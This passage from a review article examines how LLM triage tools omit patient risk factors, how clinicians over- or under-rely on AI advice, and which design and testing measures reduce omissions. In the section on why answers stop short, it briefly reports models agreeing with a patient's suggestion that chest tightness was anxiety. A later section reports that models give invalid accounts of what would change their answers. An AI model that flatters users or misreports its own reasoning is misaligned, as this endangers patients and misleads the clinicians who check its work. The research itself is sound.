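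Other design choices also limit the result. One physician wrote all the scenarios and selected those that had triggered caution in at least four models during pilot tests. The paired questions differ in who is asking, but also in wording and at least one clinical detail, so the person's role alone does not explain the gap. Refusing the schedule may have been sensible, since no guideline supports the ten-day plan in the reference answer.

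### Why an answer may stop short

Training on probable text may lead models to favour ordinary advice over action against an unlikely danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that very urgent and very minor cases are rarer in training data, which would explain why ChatGPT Health did best at the middle levels of urgency. They did not examine the training data or test this explanation. The explanation fits the headache study by Auger and Scott, where models fell back on common diagnoses when facts were missing. It fits the ketoacidosis answers less well, because some had already named the dangerous diagnosis, and it doesn't explain the perfect results for stroke and meningitis.

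A second possibility is that training rewards agreeable answers, as Sivanathan and colleagues argue. The patient with chest tightness had suggested it was anxiety, and the model largely agreed. Adding minimising comments to a case is a similar test, but the comments changed the advice only in borderline cases, and in both directions. None of these studies compared versions of a model trained with and without a reward for pleasing users, which would test the explanation directly.

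Gringras proposes that safety training penalizes harmful statements more heavily than harmful omissions, so models learn to withhold specifics. The gap between answers to patients and doctors is consistent with this, but it did not clearly increase with the amount of safety training, and five models are too few to settle the question. Such caution could explain a missing dose or schedule, but it explains the asthma answers poorly, because the answer least likely to draw blame would be to send the patient to the emergency department.

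Models may leave out some recommendations simply because nobody told them to give a complete answer. When Wu and colleagues told general-purpose LLMs to be complete, the models' scores improved, so they must have been able to produce some of the recommendations they had left out. The same instruction lowered the scores of the specialised clinical tools, whose developers had probably already written detailed instructions of their own.

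## Whether clinicians catch what the model left out

Developers, hospitals and, to some extent, the law rely on clinicians as the last safeguard against flawed advice from a model. This safeguard works better for false statements than for omissions. A nurse can check a false statement against the chart. But if the model leaves out the warfarin and puts the man with the nosebleed at level 4, the nurse has to think of blood thinners unprompted, find out whether he takes one, and notice that the level doesn't account for it.

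Wu and colleagues warn that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". How hard an omission is to catch depends on who knows the missing fact. A nurse who heard about the warfarin a minute ago may well notice that the answer leaves it out, but a physician who reads only a summary an hour later probably won't. In the headache case that Sivanathan and colleagues invented, only the patient knew that the pain had peaked within seconds, so a clinician checking the tool's answer against its input would have found nothing to correct.

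### Two ways to trust a machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two errors that result from it. A clinician may follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, or may fail to act because the system didn't prompt them to. When a model leaves out a risk factor, a clinician who makes the second error leaves it out of the decision too.

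Most experiments measure how often people accept a wrong answer, because researchers can insert one and count how many people repeat it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

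These radiologists could check a wrong suggestion against the image in front of them, but a nurse whose notes don't mention warfarin lacks the information needed to notice the omission. Fluent text might make the bias worse, because it can sound more certain than the evidence justifies. The review calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### Forty-four physicians and three flawed answers

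*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three vignettes.

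Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed recommendations also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

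NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors could only affect physicians who opened the recommendations, so the average loss among them was probably closer to 20 points.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that the result reflects bad information more than automation bias. The trial's design allows for this explanation. Anyone who consults a reference book with errors in it will do worse, whether or not they trust books too much. Both groups had AI recommendations available, so the 14 points are the difference between having good advice and having bad advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the errors made physicians score lower than they would have alone. To separate the two explanations, a trial would need to give some physicians the same wrong advice under a colleague's name.

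The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI. This doesn't prove a bias toward AI advice, since a false statement from any source might have the same effect.

Training readers to be more sceptical might reduce automation bias, but it would help less when a physician has no independent way to check the advice. This distinction is hard to apply to omissions, because an answer that leaves out warfarin may contain no bad information. The trial reports no separate result for missing facts, so its 14-point difference is only indirect evidence about omissions.

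### A traffic light beside the answer

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a way to make physicians more selective. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

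Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, plus an accuracy rating for each recommendation with a red, yellow or green light. Each rating was an average of scores from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which helped.

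This is encouraging evidence that physicians can use a warning to direct their attention, but it is weaker evidence about omissions, because another LLM may spot an error that researchers inserted on purpose more easily than one that models tend to share. In the triage interviews studied by Srirag and colleagues, six models agreed with each other far more than with the recorded triage levels. If the notes leave out warfarin, three more models reading the same notes could all approve level 4, and even a red light would not show the nurse which fact to look for.

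### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined what clinicians do with advice during ordinary work, which vignettes can't show. The LLM was built into the record system of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, and a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Because these were primary care clinics, the results don't measure how emergency staff would respond.

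The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of encounters, but the panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. Sivanathan and colleagues report that 46.2% of these involved an inappropriate medicine and 31.6% left out a critical possible diagnosis. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of cases, but follow-up found no resulting adverse outcomes.

The 59% figure combines wrong medicines with missing diagnoses, so the rate for omissions alone could be higher or lower. Clinicians also have to write down a wrong prescription to adopt it, whereas they can adopt an omission by leaving the notes as they are.

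The absence of adverse outcomes is reassuring, but only 67 harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes, so the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 4%. Many primary care patients also have minor illnesses and recover whatever the clinician does. Patients with a dissection or a bleed around the brain are less likely to do so.

The same study gives evidence of benefit. In 118 encounters, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was entirely gone from the final notes. That is more than the 67 harmful recommendations that remained, though the counts don't measure how serious each problem was. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, which suggests that they did not just copy whatever the tool produced. Agweyu and colleagues are nonetheless concerned that clinicians adopted harmful and beneficial advice at different rates.

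### When clinicians ignore good advice

Many of the same researchers then ran a trial in 16 facilities of Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network, between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without LLM assistance. The tool issued a red alert when it classified something in the clinician's notes as wrong or harmful.

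An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and the clinicians' responses to them.

| Panel's finding | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it in part | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Clinician's decision to follow it or not was unjustified | 71.6% |

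Only 82 alerts fell outside the first row, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned sound advice. In this trial, clinicians failed to use good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But the alerts did not cover risks the tool had missed, so this finding doesn't show how clinicians handled omissions.

Better advice also did not clearly improve patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study by Penda and OpenAI, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Fewer errors in the notes may not change outcomes much when most patients would have recovered anyway.

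American physicians also left useful advice unused. In the randomised part of the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues asked 101 attending physicians to write management plans for six outpatient cases each. Every physician completed two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they chose. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Some physicians hardly used the AI, and those who used it exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. Even with access to AI, physicians scored below the leading LLMs working alone.

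The researchers then compared 222 of the conversations with the physicians' plans that followed. Physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, but they also included some that it had not. If they had added all of its appropriate suggestions to their plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the model did.

Some of these omissions were probably reasonable, since a busy physician may not write down every piece of counselling or follow-up. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in a trial of 50 physicians, including emergency physicians. Access to an LLM did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the LLM alone scored higher than they did. The model in that trial is now old, but a better model does not by itself ensure that physicians include its suggestions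 in their plans.

### When a reminder outweighs a blind spot

A model can remind a nurse of a risk factor that the nurse would have forgotten. It can also make the nurse less likely to look for one that it doesn't mention. The net effect depends on three rates:

missed = m × r + (1 − m) × d

Here m is how often the model omits a risk factor that the patient has, r is how often the nurse then misses it too, and d is how often the nurse disregards the factor when the model mentions it. The table uses invented rates for patients who take a blood thinner and a nurse who, working alone, would miss the blood thinner in 20% of them.

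| Situation | m | r | d | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse stays as alert as before | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Nurse relies on the model completely | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Nurse relies on it partly and disregards some reminders | 10% | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Nurse relies completely on a weaker model | 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |

A nurse who relies completely on the better model halves their error rate but gives up 8 of the 18 percentage points that an alert nurse would gain from it. In the third row, disregarded reminders account for 9 of the 14 percentage points, so a hospital that worried only about automation bias would overlook the larger problem. The first row is optimistic because it assumes that the nurse and the model miss different patients. If both miss a blood thinner whenever the patient doesn't volunteer it, r is much higher than 20% even for a fully alert nurse.

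None of the studies above measured these three rates for one risk factor. According to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, junior readers of medical images gain the most from correct AI advice and are also the most susceptible to incorrect advice. Emergency medicine specialists also improved, by 42.6 points on subtle cases, with help from an AI that looks for a collapsed lung. The size of these effects may not carry over to LLMs, partly because a reader can check an image-reading AI's finding by looking at the image again.

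### Asking the model to explain itself

A nurse who doubts the level 4 rating could read the model's explanation to see whether it accounted for blood thinners. If the nurse knows about the warfarin and the explanation doesn't mention it, the omission is a useful warning. But a mention is only weak reassurance, since the model that attributed a patient's chest tightness to anxiety had also mentioned the heart disease. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

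The nurse could instead ask what would have changed the model's answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can answer this correctly. In its introductory example, a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have led to a low-risk rating, and the model replies that a pressure of 110 would have. The reply is valid only if the model gives a low-risk rating when someone enters the same man's details with a pressure of 110 in a new conversation.

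To check such replies, the researchers used simple tasks with few inputs. The heart disease task used only age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. They asked each of seven models for a prediction on all 1,936 combinations of values, which showed where that model's answer changed. They then asked the model to alter each case so that its prediction would change, and compared its reply with the predictions it had already given.

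When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the proposed changes were usually valid but much larger than necessary. On heart disease, o3 went past the point where its answer flipped by half the full range of the data, on average. In 34% of its replies, it chose the most extreme case available. A clinician learns almost nothing about which fact mattered from being told that an old man with very high blood pressure would be low risk if he were young and healthy.

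When the models were asked for the smallest possible change on a task about income, the share of valid replies fell from an average of 97% to 36%, because most of the changes were too small to alter the prediction. On heart disease, the models found a smallest change that worked in only 10% to 19% of cases. A clinician who believed a failed reply would be wrong about what the model was responding to.

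Random variation in the models' answers explains little of this. For one model, 91.4% of the failed replies still failed across 50 rewordings of the question. Neither more capable models nor those that reasoned at length were clearly better. The models are now old, though, and newer ones may describe their own behaviour more accurately.

The test covers only facts in the prompt. If nobody has recorded whether the man with the nosebleed takes a blood thinner, even a perfect account of how the recorded facts affected the answer would leave it out. An open question might still help. The reply could be that a patient on a blood thinner would have been given level 2, which could prompt the nurse to ask him whether he takes one. That reminder would be useful even if the reply described the model's behaviour incorrectly. Mayne and colleagues did not test this use. To learn whether warfarin would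 change the level, the nurse would have to add it to the notes and run the case again in a new conversation.

### Emergency staff under time pressure

All of these checks take time. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, about five times the 2.4 minutes that triage took in the study of the SINEH scale. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. Omissions are a particular concern because checking for them may require asking the patient another question or searching old records.

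Emergency physicians also tend to disregard alerts early in a case, when they are taking in a lot of information, and to respond to them better later. Because triage comes at the beginning, a reminder to ask about blood thinners might arrive when staff are least ready to use it, even though the answer would be easy to get from the patient.

The closest live study, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), piloted SHAKED, a system built on several LLMs, in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. It found that the hospital could integrate the system safely, but that clinicians' use of it fell steadily over four weeks. Yesil, who appears to be describing the same study, attributes falling use during shifts to exhaustion. Physicians who stop using the tool can't be misled by its omissions, but they also lose its reminders, perhaps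 at the point in a shift when reminders would be most useful.

A registered study at Rambam Health Care Campus in Israel, listed by Syfrah, comes closer to measuring the effect on physicians' decisions. It plans to assess how using an LLM's recommendations affects emergency physicians' diagnostic accuracy. *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System* aims to examine whether emergency staff who adopt AI suggestions make more accurate diagnoses. Neither aim distinguishes wrong suggestions from missing ones.

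The best result for triage nurses comes from a study, summarised by Xi, of a different kind of tool. It found that when nurses had AI support, they recognised critical illness better and patients moved through the department faster. But the tool probably gave nurses a risk estimate rather than a written answer, so the result can't show whether they would notice what an LLM's explanation leaves out. Testing that would require giving nurses answers with a known risk factor missing, at the pace of real triage, and counting how often they ask about that factor.

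## Design measures against omissions

Designers can make a triage tool less likely to miss a risk factor, but nobody has yet shown in a live emergency department that doing so protects patients. The evidence comes from simulated patients, old records and a message service for new mothers. It suggests that tools should use explicit clinical rules and never treat a missing answer as "no".

| Measure | Failure it targets | Main cost |
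|---|---|---|
| Required list of risk factors | Nobody asks about the fact | Interview time |
| Rules and scores in ordinary code | The model has the fact but gives it too little weight | Clinicians must write and maintain the rules |
| Source line beside each fact | The model misreads or invents a fact | Reading time |
| Deferral | The model answers when it has too little evidence | A nurse must still decide the hard cases |
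| A second model as a checker | One model overlooks something | More computing, and blind spots that models share |
| Permission only to raise urgency | A nurse lowers a correct level on the model's advice | More overtriage |

### A required list with three possible answers

For each complaint, clinicians would write a short list of risk factors that could change the decision. The software would mark each one as present, denied or not asked. For a nosebleed, the list would include blood thinners. The tool could recommend level 1 or 2 at any time, but it could not show level 4 while blood thinners were marked "not asked". It would show the nurse the question instead.

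Without such a list, a blank can easily be mistaken for a denial. In *Subgroup Differences in Agreement Between an Algorithm Guided Large Language Model*, Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the details of 1,960 visits to a Turkish emergency department, each as one line of fixed fields. Their example line describes a 21-year-old woman with a headache and has "none" under other illnesses. This entry does not show whether she denied having any or nobody asked her.

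Software can also work out which unasked items matter. For the HEART score, it could calculate the total twice, first with every unasked risk factor absent and then with all of them present. The 52-year-old smoker with chest pain would score 3 and 4, so the tool could not classify him as low risk until someone asked about the missing risk factors. If both totals were 4 or more, the missing answers could not put him in the low-risk group. This method would also catch the patient with both diabetes and high blood pressure, whom a tool would miss if it checked one unasked question at a time.

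None of the studies here compared triage with and without such a list. Limited evidence suggests that a fuller history helps. Albalawi and colleagues found that adding a nurse-patient conversation to the structured data cut GPT-5.2's undertriage by 79.7% in 1,000 simulated cases. However, GPT-4.1 wrote those conversations from prompts that included the correct triage level and described how patients at each level should behave. Some of the improvement may come from clues to the correct level in the conversations.

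### Letting code apply the rules

A language model can recognise that "on a thinner since the clot in her leg" refers to a blood thinner. Ordinary code can then apply the rule that a nosebleed in someone on a blood thinner means level 2. Once the model has extracted the fact, the code cannot give it too little weight.

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a live system that helps nurses at the non-profit Noora Health find emergencies among more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp. An LLM translates each message into English and extracts symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy. Code then applies 231 rules written by clinicians. For example, reduced movement of the baby counts as an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

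The researchers compared three designs on 427 real messages, of which 147 described emergencies.

| Design | Emergencies found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM decides, using a list of danger signs | 56.5% | 65.4% |
| LLM decides, using the written rules | 83.7% | 58.6% |
| LLM extracts facts and code decides | 81.0% | 62.0% |

Writing down the rules produced most of the gain, and moving them into code did not clearly improve accuracy. However, when the rules are in code, clinicians can find and correct a mistake. In one missed emergency, a pregnant woman had a blood pressure of 167. The LLM had correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women enrolled in the high-risk pregnancy programme. Clinicians could widen the rule without changing the model or repeating an expensive evaluation.

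TRACE still missed 28 of the 147 emergencies, and it doesn't request missing context. If neither the message nor the patient's profile gives the stage of pregnancy, the code may apply the wrong rule. A system with coded rules therefore needs a way to collect the facts those rules depend on.

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, report a larger gain for telephone triage. Their LLM selects one of the guidelines that telephone nurses use and works through its questions. Accuracy was 0.95, compared with 0.47 for an LLM without the guidelines. The researchers work at Vstorm, a Polish company, so an independent test would be more convincing.

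Putting rules in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow them. Halıcı and colleagues gave ChatGPT their hospital's five-level triage rules, and its rating matched the staff's in 71.3% of visits. But it identified only 63% of the patients whom staff had rated urgent. It rated 9.8% of all patients lower than staff did, and this was more common among patients who were older, had diabetes or had an injury. The prompt listed the diabetes, so the model had that information when it rated those patients. The study did not check the staff's ratings against outcomes, so the staff may have been wrong about some of these patients.

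### A structured tool that undertriaged more

Adding structure can also make a tool less safe. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFE-Triage, a framework for evaluating triage tools, and uses it to compare two designs. In the plain version, GPT-5.2 does the whole task from a prompt. In the rule-augmented version, a statistical model calculates the ESI level, fixed rules determine most of the yes-or-no questions, and an LLM words the questions and writes the diagnosis and summary.

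Both versions assigned levels to 10,030 past emergency patients, and the researchers compared these with the triage nurses' levels.

| Result | Plain version | Rule-augmented version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Undertriage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Overtriage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients rated as less urgent | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Undertriage in acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |

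The size of the errors differed too. The rule-augmented version put 45.1% of the level 1 patients at level 3 or lower, compared with 1.9% for the plain version.

The rule-augmented version was less accurate than the plain version but more consistent. Over 20 runs of each of 40 vignettes, it gave each vignette the same ESI level every time, while the plain version gave its most common level in 85% of runs on average. A hospital could mistake that consistency for safety. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a test on Japanese vignettes, also found that settings that made a model's answers more reproducible did not stop it from undertriaging patients with red flags.

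The same 40-vignette runs had a serious flaw. The rule-augmented version's simulated patient could answer only yes or no, and answered "no" whenever the record didn't mention a symptom. It answered "no" 78% of the time, and the researchers could not determine how many of those answers were real denials. The plain version's simulated patient could say that the information was unknown.

The study does not support blaming the 29.8% undertriage rate on these false denials. The 10,030 cases involved no simulated conversation, and even in the vignettes, the statistical model calculated the triage level from the case record, not from the simulated answers.

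The software coded undocumented symptoms as absent in the larger test too. This may have contributed to the undertriage, but nobody repeated the test with those symptoms marked as unknown. The two versions also differed in their questions, their LLMs and whether an LLM chose the triage level, so Heerschap and colleagues do not attribute the gap to any single component.

A supplementary test gives a clearer result because it changed only one input, replacing the text of each chief complaint with a standard code and its label. The plain version's undertriage rose from 13.1% to 27.6%, and its overtriage fell from 29.5% to 12.3%. Reducing a patient's words to a category can therefore make a model's triage much less cautious. Exact accuracy rose slightly, to 60.1%, so accuracy alone would have made the change look like an improvement.

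Neither version received vital signs, while the nurses had measured them and could see the patient, so some of the apparent undertriage may be reasonable given the missing information. This makes both undertriage rates hard to interpret but does not by itself explain the difference between them. The rule-augmented version had an advantage in the large test because the researchers had fitted its statistical model to the same 10,030 cases. On cases held back from fitting, its exact accuracy was 39.6%.

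### A chatbot that waits for an answer

Yes-or-no questions can work well in simulation if the software doesn't guess the answers. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built at the University of California San Diego that follows 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association guide. If a reply is vague or off the subject, the chatbot asks again, and it moves to the next question only after a clear yes or no.

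The chatbot interpreted simulated replies acceptably 99.1% of the time, with asking again counted as acceptable. For on-topic replies, the only errors were cases where it moved on with the wrong answer. It chose the right flowchart for 84.66% of opening statements. Becker's Hospital Review reports similar figures for the version published in *Nature Health* in April 2026.

Choosing the wrong chart creates a greater risk of omissions than misreading a patient's answers. Suppose each patient must answer five questions, and the chatbot handles each answer correctly 99.1% of the time. Out of 1,000 patients, about 153 would start on the wrong chart. Of the 847 on the right chart, about 37 would have at least one answer misread. If only the right chart asks about blood thinners, the 153 patients on the wrong chart might never be asked about them, however accurately the chatbot follows that chart.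 The system has no way to detect or recover from a wrong choice.

In one simulated case, a 12-year-old girl reported an uncomfortable feeling in her chest that was making her anxious. The chatbot chose the chart for anxiety instead of the one for chest pain. Other mistakes were less worrying, such as choosing the chart for heavy periods instead of the one for painful periods, and a closely related chart may include some of the same questions. The 15% error rate therefore doesn't measure how often the chatbot would miss an emergency.

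If patients were shown the three closest charts, the right one would be among them 95.29% of the time, but they would then have to choose it. A safer design would be to ask every patient about a few widely important risk factors, such as blood thinners, pregnancy and immune suppression, before choosing a chart.

Real patients may be harder to match to a chart, because LLMs wrote the test statements from the charts' names and descriptions. The test also measured whether the chatbot followed the charts, not whether the charts' advice was right for the patient.

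### Showing where each fact came from

A tool can display the sentence from the record or conversation that supports each fact. A nurse can then check that "takes warfarin" comes from this patient's medication list and not from a note about a relative.

In one of TRACE's false alarms, a mother asked what to do if there was swelling on her unborn baby's lungs. The LLM extracted "breathing difficulty" as her own symptom, and the code flagged an emergency. A nurse who saw her question beside the extracted symptom could spot the mistake in seconds.

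This measure does little for a fact the tool has left out, because there is no line to display. It would help more combined with the required list, where "blood thinners: not asked" would appear with no source beside it.

None of these studies measured whether nurses at a triage desk read source lines. But clinicians have used TRACE's records to improve the system, and have added 48 rules since its launch in June 2026.

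### Deferring when the evidence is thin

A tool can also decline to give a level and pass the case to a nurse. LLMs seldom do this unprompted, and their stated confidence is often far from their accuracy, so a designer needs another way to decide when to defer. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, build the decision into a classifier that outputs an ESI level and doesn't write text. It works in five steps:

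1. One part of the classifier reads structured data, such as age and vital signs, and another reads the chief complaint. Each gives every triage level an evidence score of zero or more.
2. The classifier adds 1 to each score and divides by the new total, S, to get a probability for each level. The uncertainty is 5/S. With no evidence, S is 5, each level has a probability of 20%, and the uncertainty is 1. With 45 units of evidence, S is 50 and the uncertainty falls to 0.1.
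3. It estimates how reliable each source is. For the structured data, this is the share of fields that contain a value, with important fields counting for more. For the complaint, it depends on the length of the text and how clearly the text points to one level.
4. It measures how much the two sources disagree and combines their evidence, giving less weight to a source that is unreliable or in conflict with the other. Both can lose weight at once, which leaves little total evidence and high uncertainty.
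5. It combines these measures with the gap between the two most probable levels to produce a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the score is below a set threshold, the classifier defers.

In a data set of 418,100 visits, the classifier undertriaged 9.6% of test patients when it had to answer every time. When it could defer 20% of cases, it undertriaged 4.7% of the rest. On a second data set, the rate fell from 11.2% to 5.3%.

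Without deferral, the classifier would undertriage about 9.6 of every 100 patients. When it deferred 20 of them, it undertriaged about 3.8 of the remaining 80. The other 5.8 were among the deferred patients, so it would have undertriaged about 29% of that group. The classifier identified difficult cases well, but someone still had to triage them, and patients benefit only if nurses do better on these cases than the classifier would have.

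A simpler selection method reached 5.1% on the same predictions, so most of the improvement comes from deferring risky cases. The elaborate confidence score adds a little more.

The classifier would probably not defer the man with the nosebleed, because his complaint is clear, his vital signs are complete, and the data it uses contain no medicines or earlier illnesses. Adding a field for blood thinners would only partly solve this, because Qiang and colleagues give each field the same weight for every patient. A blank in that field would lower the reliability score as much for a sprained ankle as for a nosebleed. The required list avoids this problem because it depends on the complaint.

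### Models that check one another

A second model could check the first one's answer for missing risk factors. The closest evidence comes from SAFE-Triage, in which GPT-5.2 and clinicians scored the two tools' outputs on the same six-point scales. GPT-5.2's scores had an average correlation of only 0.19 with the clinicians' scores. This figure may understate GPT-5.2's ability as a checker, because the clinicians gave the plain version close to full marks for almost everything, which leaves little variation to correlate.

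The checker did better when it also received a version of the output that clinicians had corrected and added questions to. The correlation for whether the rule-augmented version had asked enough questions rose from 0.44 to 0.63. A checker may therefore work better with a list of what the answer should contain than with a general instruction to find mistakes.

Agreement between two models should not lift a block on a low-risk answer when nobody has asked about blood thinners. Two models can agree because they miss the same things, as the six models in the simulated triage interviews probably did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 come from different companies and both agreed only weakly with the clinicians, to about the same degree, yet they preferred the same tool on 11 of 12 measures.

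### Tools that can only raise urgency

With a raise-only tool, the nurse assigns a level first and the patient gets whichever level is more urgent, the nurse's or the tool's. If the nurse chooses level 2 because the patient takes warfarin and the model omits this, the patient stays at level 2. The tool can still raise the level when the nurse has overlooked a risk factor.

There appears to be no published trial of such a tool, but the Turkish results indicate how many patients it might move up. ChatGPT rated 18.9% of patients, about 370 of the 1,960, higher than staff did. A raise-only rule would have moved all of them up and ignored ChatGPT's lower ratings for another 9.8%. The study can't show how many of the 370 needed faster care.

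CRS-Triage varied how heavily training penalised undertriage, which gives a rough idea of the trade-off with overtriage. With equal penalties, the classifier undertriaged 13.0% of patients and overtriaged 12.6%. Penalising undertriage three times as heavily as overtriage prevented 3.4 undertriage errors per 100 patients and added 2.5 overtriage errors. Raising the penalty from three times to five prevented only 1.6 more undertriage errors and added another 3.4 overtriage errors, so further gains in safety bring larger increases in overtriage and therefore in crowding.

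A raise-only tool also depends on nurses staying alert. If they start leaving risk factors for the tool to catch, the triage levels they assign will become less reliable, and the tool will miss some of those factors.

### Alarms and interview time

Most reminders to ask about a risk factor won't uncover one. In the earlier illustration, 3.2% of patients whose notes didn't mention a blood clot had in fact had one. A nurse prompted to ask all of them would hear about 30 "no" answers for every "yes". Staff who see many such prompts may start dismissing them without asking the patient, which is known as alarm fatigue.

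False alarms can also be hard to count. Since its launch, TRACE has flagged 28,535 messages as emergencies, and nurses have marked 17.8% of these flags as wrong. But when clinicians carefully labelled the test messages, 38% of TRACE's flags were wrong. Emergencies were probably more common in that set, which should have made the share of wrong flags lower, so busy nurses may be leaving many false alarms unmarked.

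Ten questions at six seconds each would add a minute to an interview that averaged 2.4 minutes in the study of the SINEH scale. Unclear answers take longer. When simulated patients gave vague replies, the flowchart chatbot treated about 76% of them as uncertain and asked again. Repeating the question won't help when patients don't know what their tablets are for. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a third route to each question for uncertain answers, which could lead to another question or to a clinician.

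If the list is too long, a nurse who cannot continue until every item has an answer may enter "denied" for questions nobody asked, leaving a false denial in the record. The software should first look for the answer in the medication list and then require a question only if the answer could change the patient's triage level. The nurse should also be able to leave an item as "not asked" and assign a more urgent level without delay.

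## Testing before and during use

A hospital needs more than one kind of test to find out whether a triage tool will overlook a stent or a blood thinner. Vasey (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, argues for evaluating such tools in steps, because their effect depends on the staff and the setting as well as the software.

| Step | What researchers do | What it can show | What it can't show |
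|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | Run the model on written cases | Whether one fact changes the answer | How often the problem arises in real patients |
| Retrospective records | Run the model on past visits | Accuracy on a hospital's own patients | What another question would have revealed |
| Silent trial | Run the model on live patients and hide its output | Whether it works with the data available at that moment | How staff respond to its advice |
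| Prospective trial | Let staff use the tool and compare the results with care without it | Effects on decisions, waiting and health | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |
| Monitoring | Track errors after the tool is in use | New failures, such as those after an update | What would have happened without the tool |

Most published evidence comes from the first step. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of LLMs in medicine, published up to early 2024, of which only 5% used data from real patient care. A later review of 4,609 studies found only 19 randomised prospective trials with real-world data.

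### Three requirements for a fair test

Sivanathan and colleagues propose three requirements for testing triage models that work with little or no clinician involvement. A model that fails such a test would also be a poor aid to a nurse.

The first requirement is to withhold information deliberately. The evaluator, who knows the diagnosis and the right disposition, gives the model an incomplete history and systematically varies what is missing. Otherwise the test can't show whether the model detects that information is missing.

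Second, evaluators should score harm as well as correct diagnoses. The score should penalise missed emergencies most heavily and reward the model for deferring when it has too little information. It should also penalise needless referrals, because sending everyone to hospital would only replace one blanket rule with another. Evaluators should judge what the model does and ignore its explanations.

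The third is to validate any software that plays the patient, using three checks:

- Clinicians who don't know which transcripts are simulated try to tell them from real ones.
- Researchers compare the rate and variety of dangerous presentations with those in real patients.
- Researchers test whether a model's results with simulated patients predict its results with real ones.

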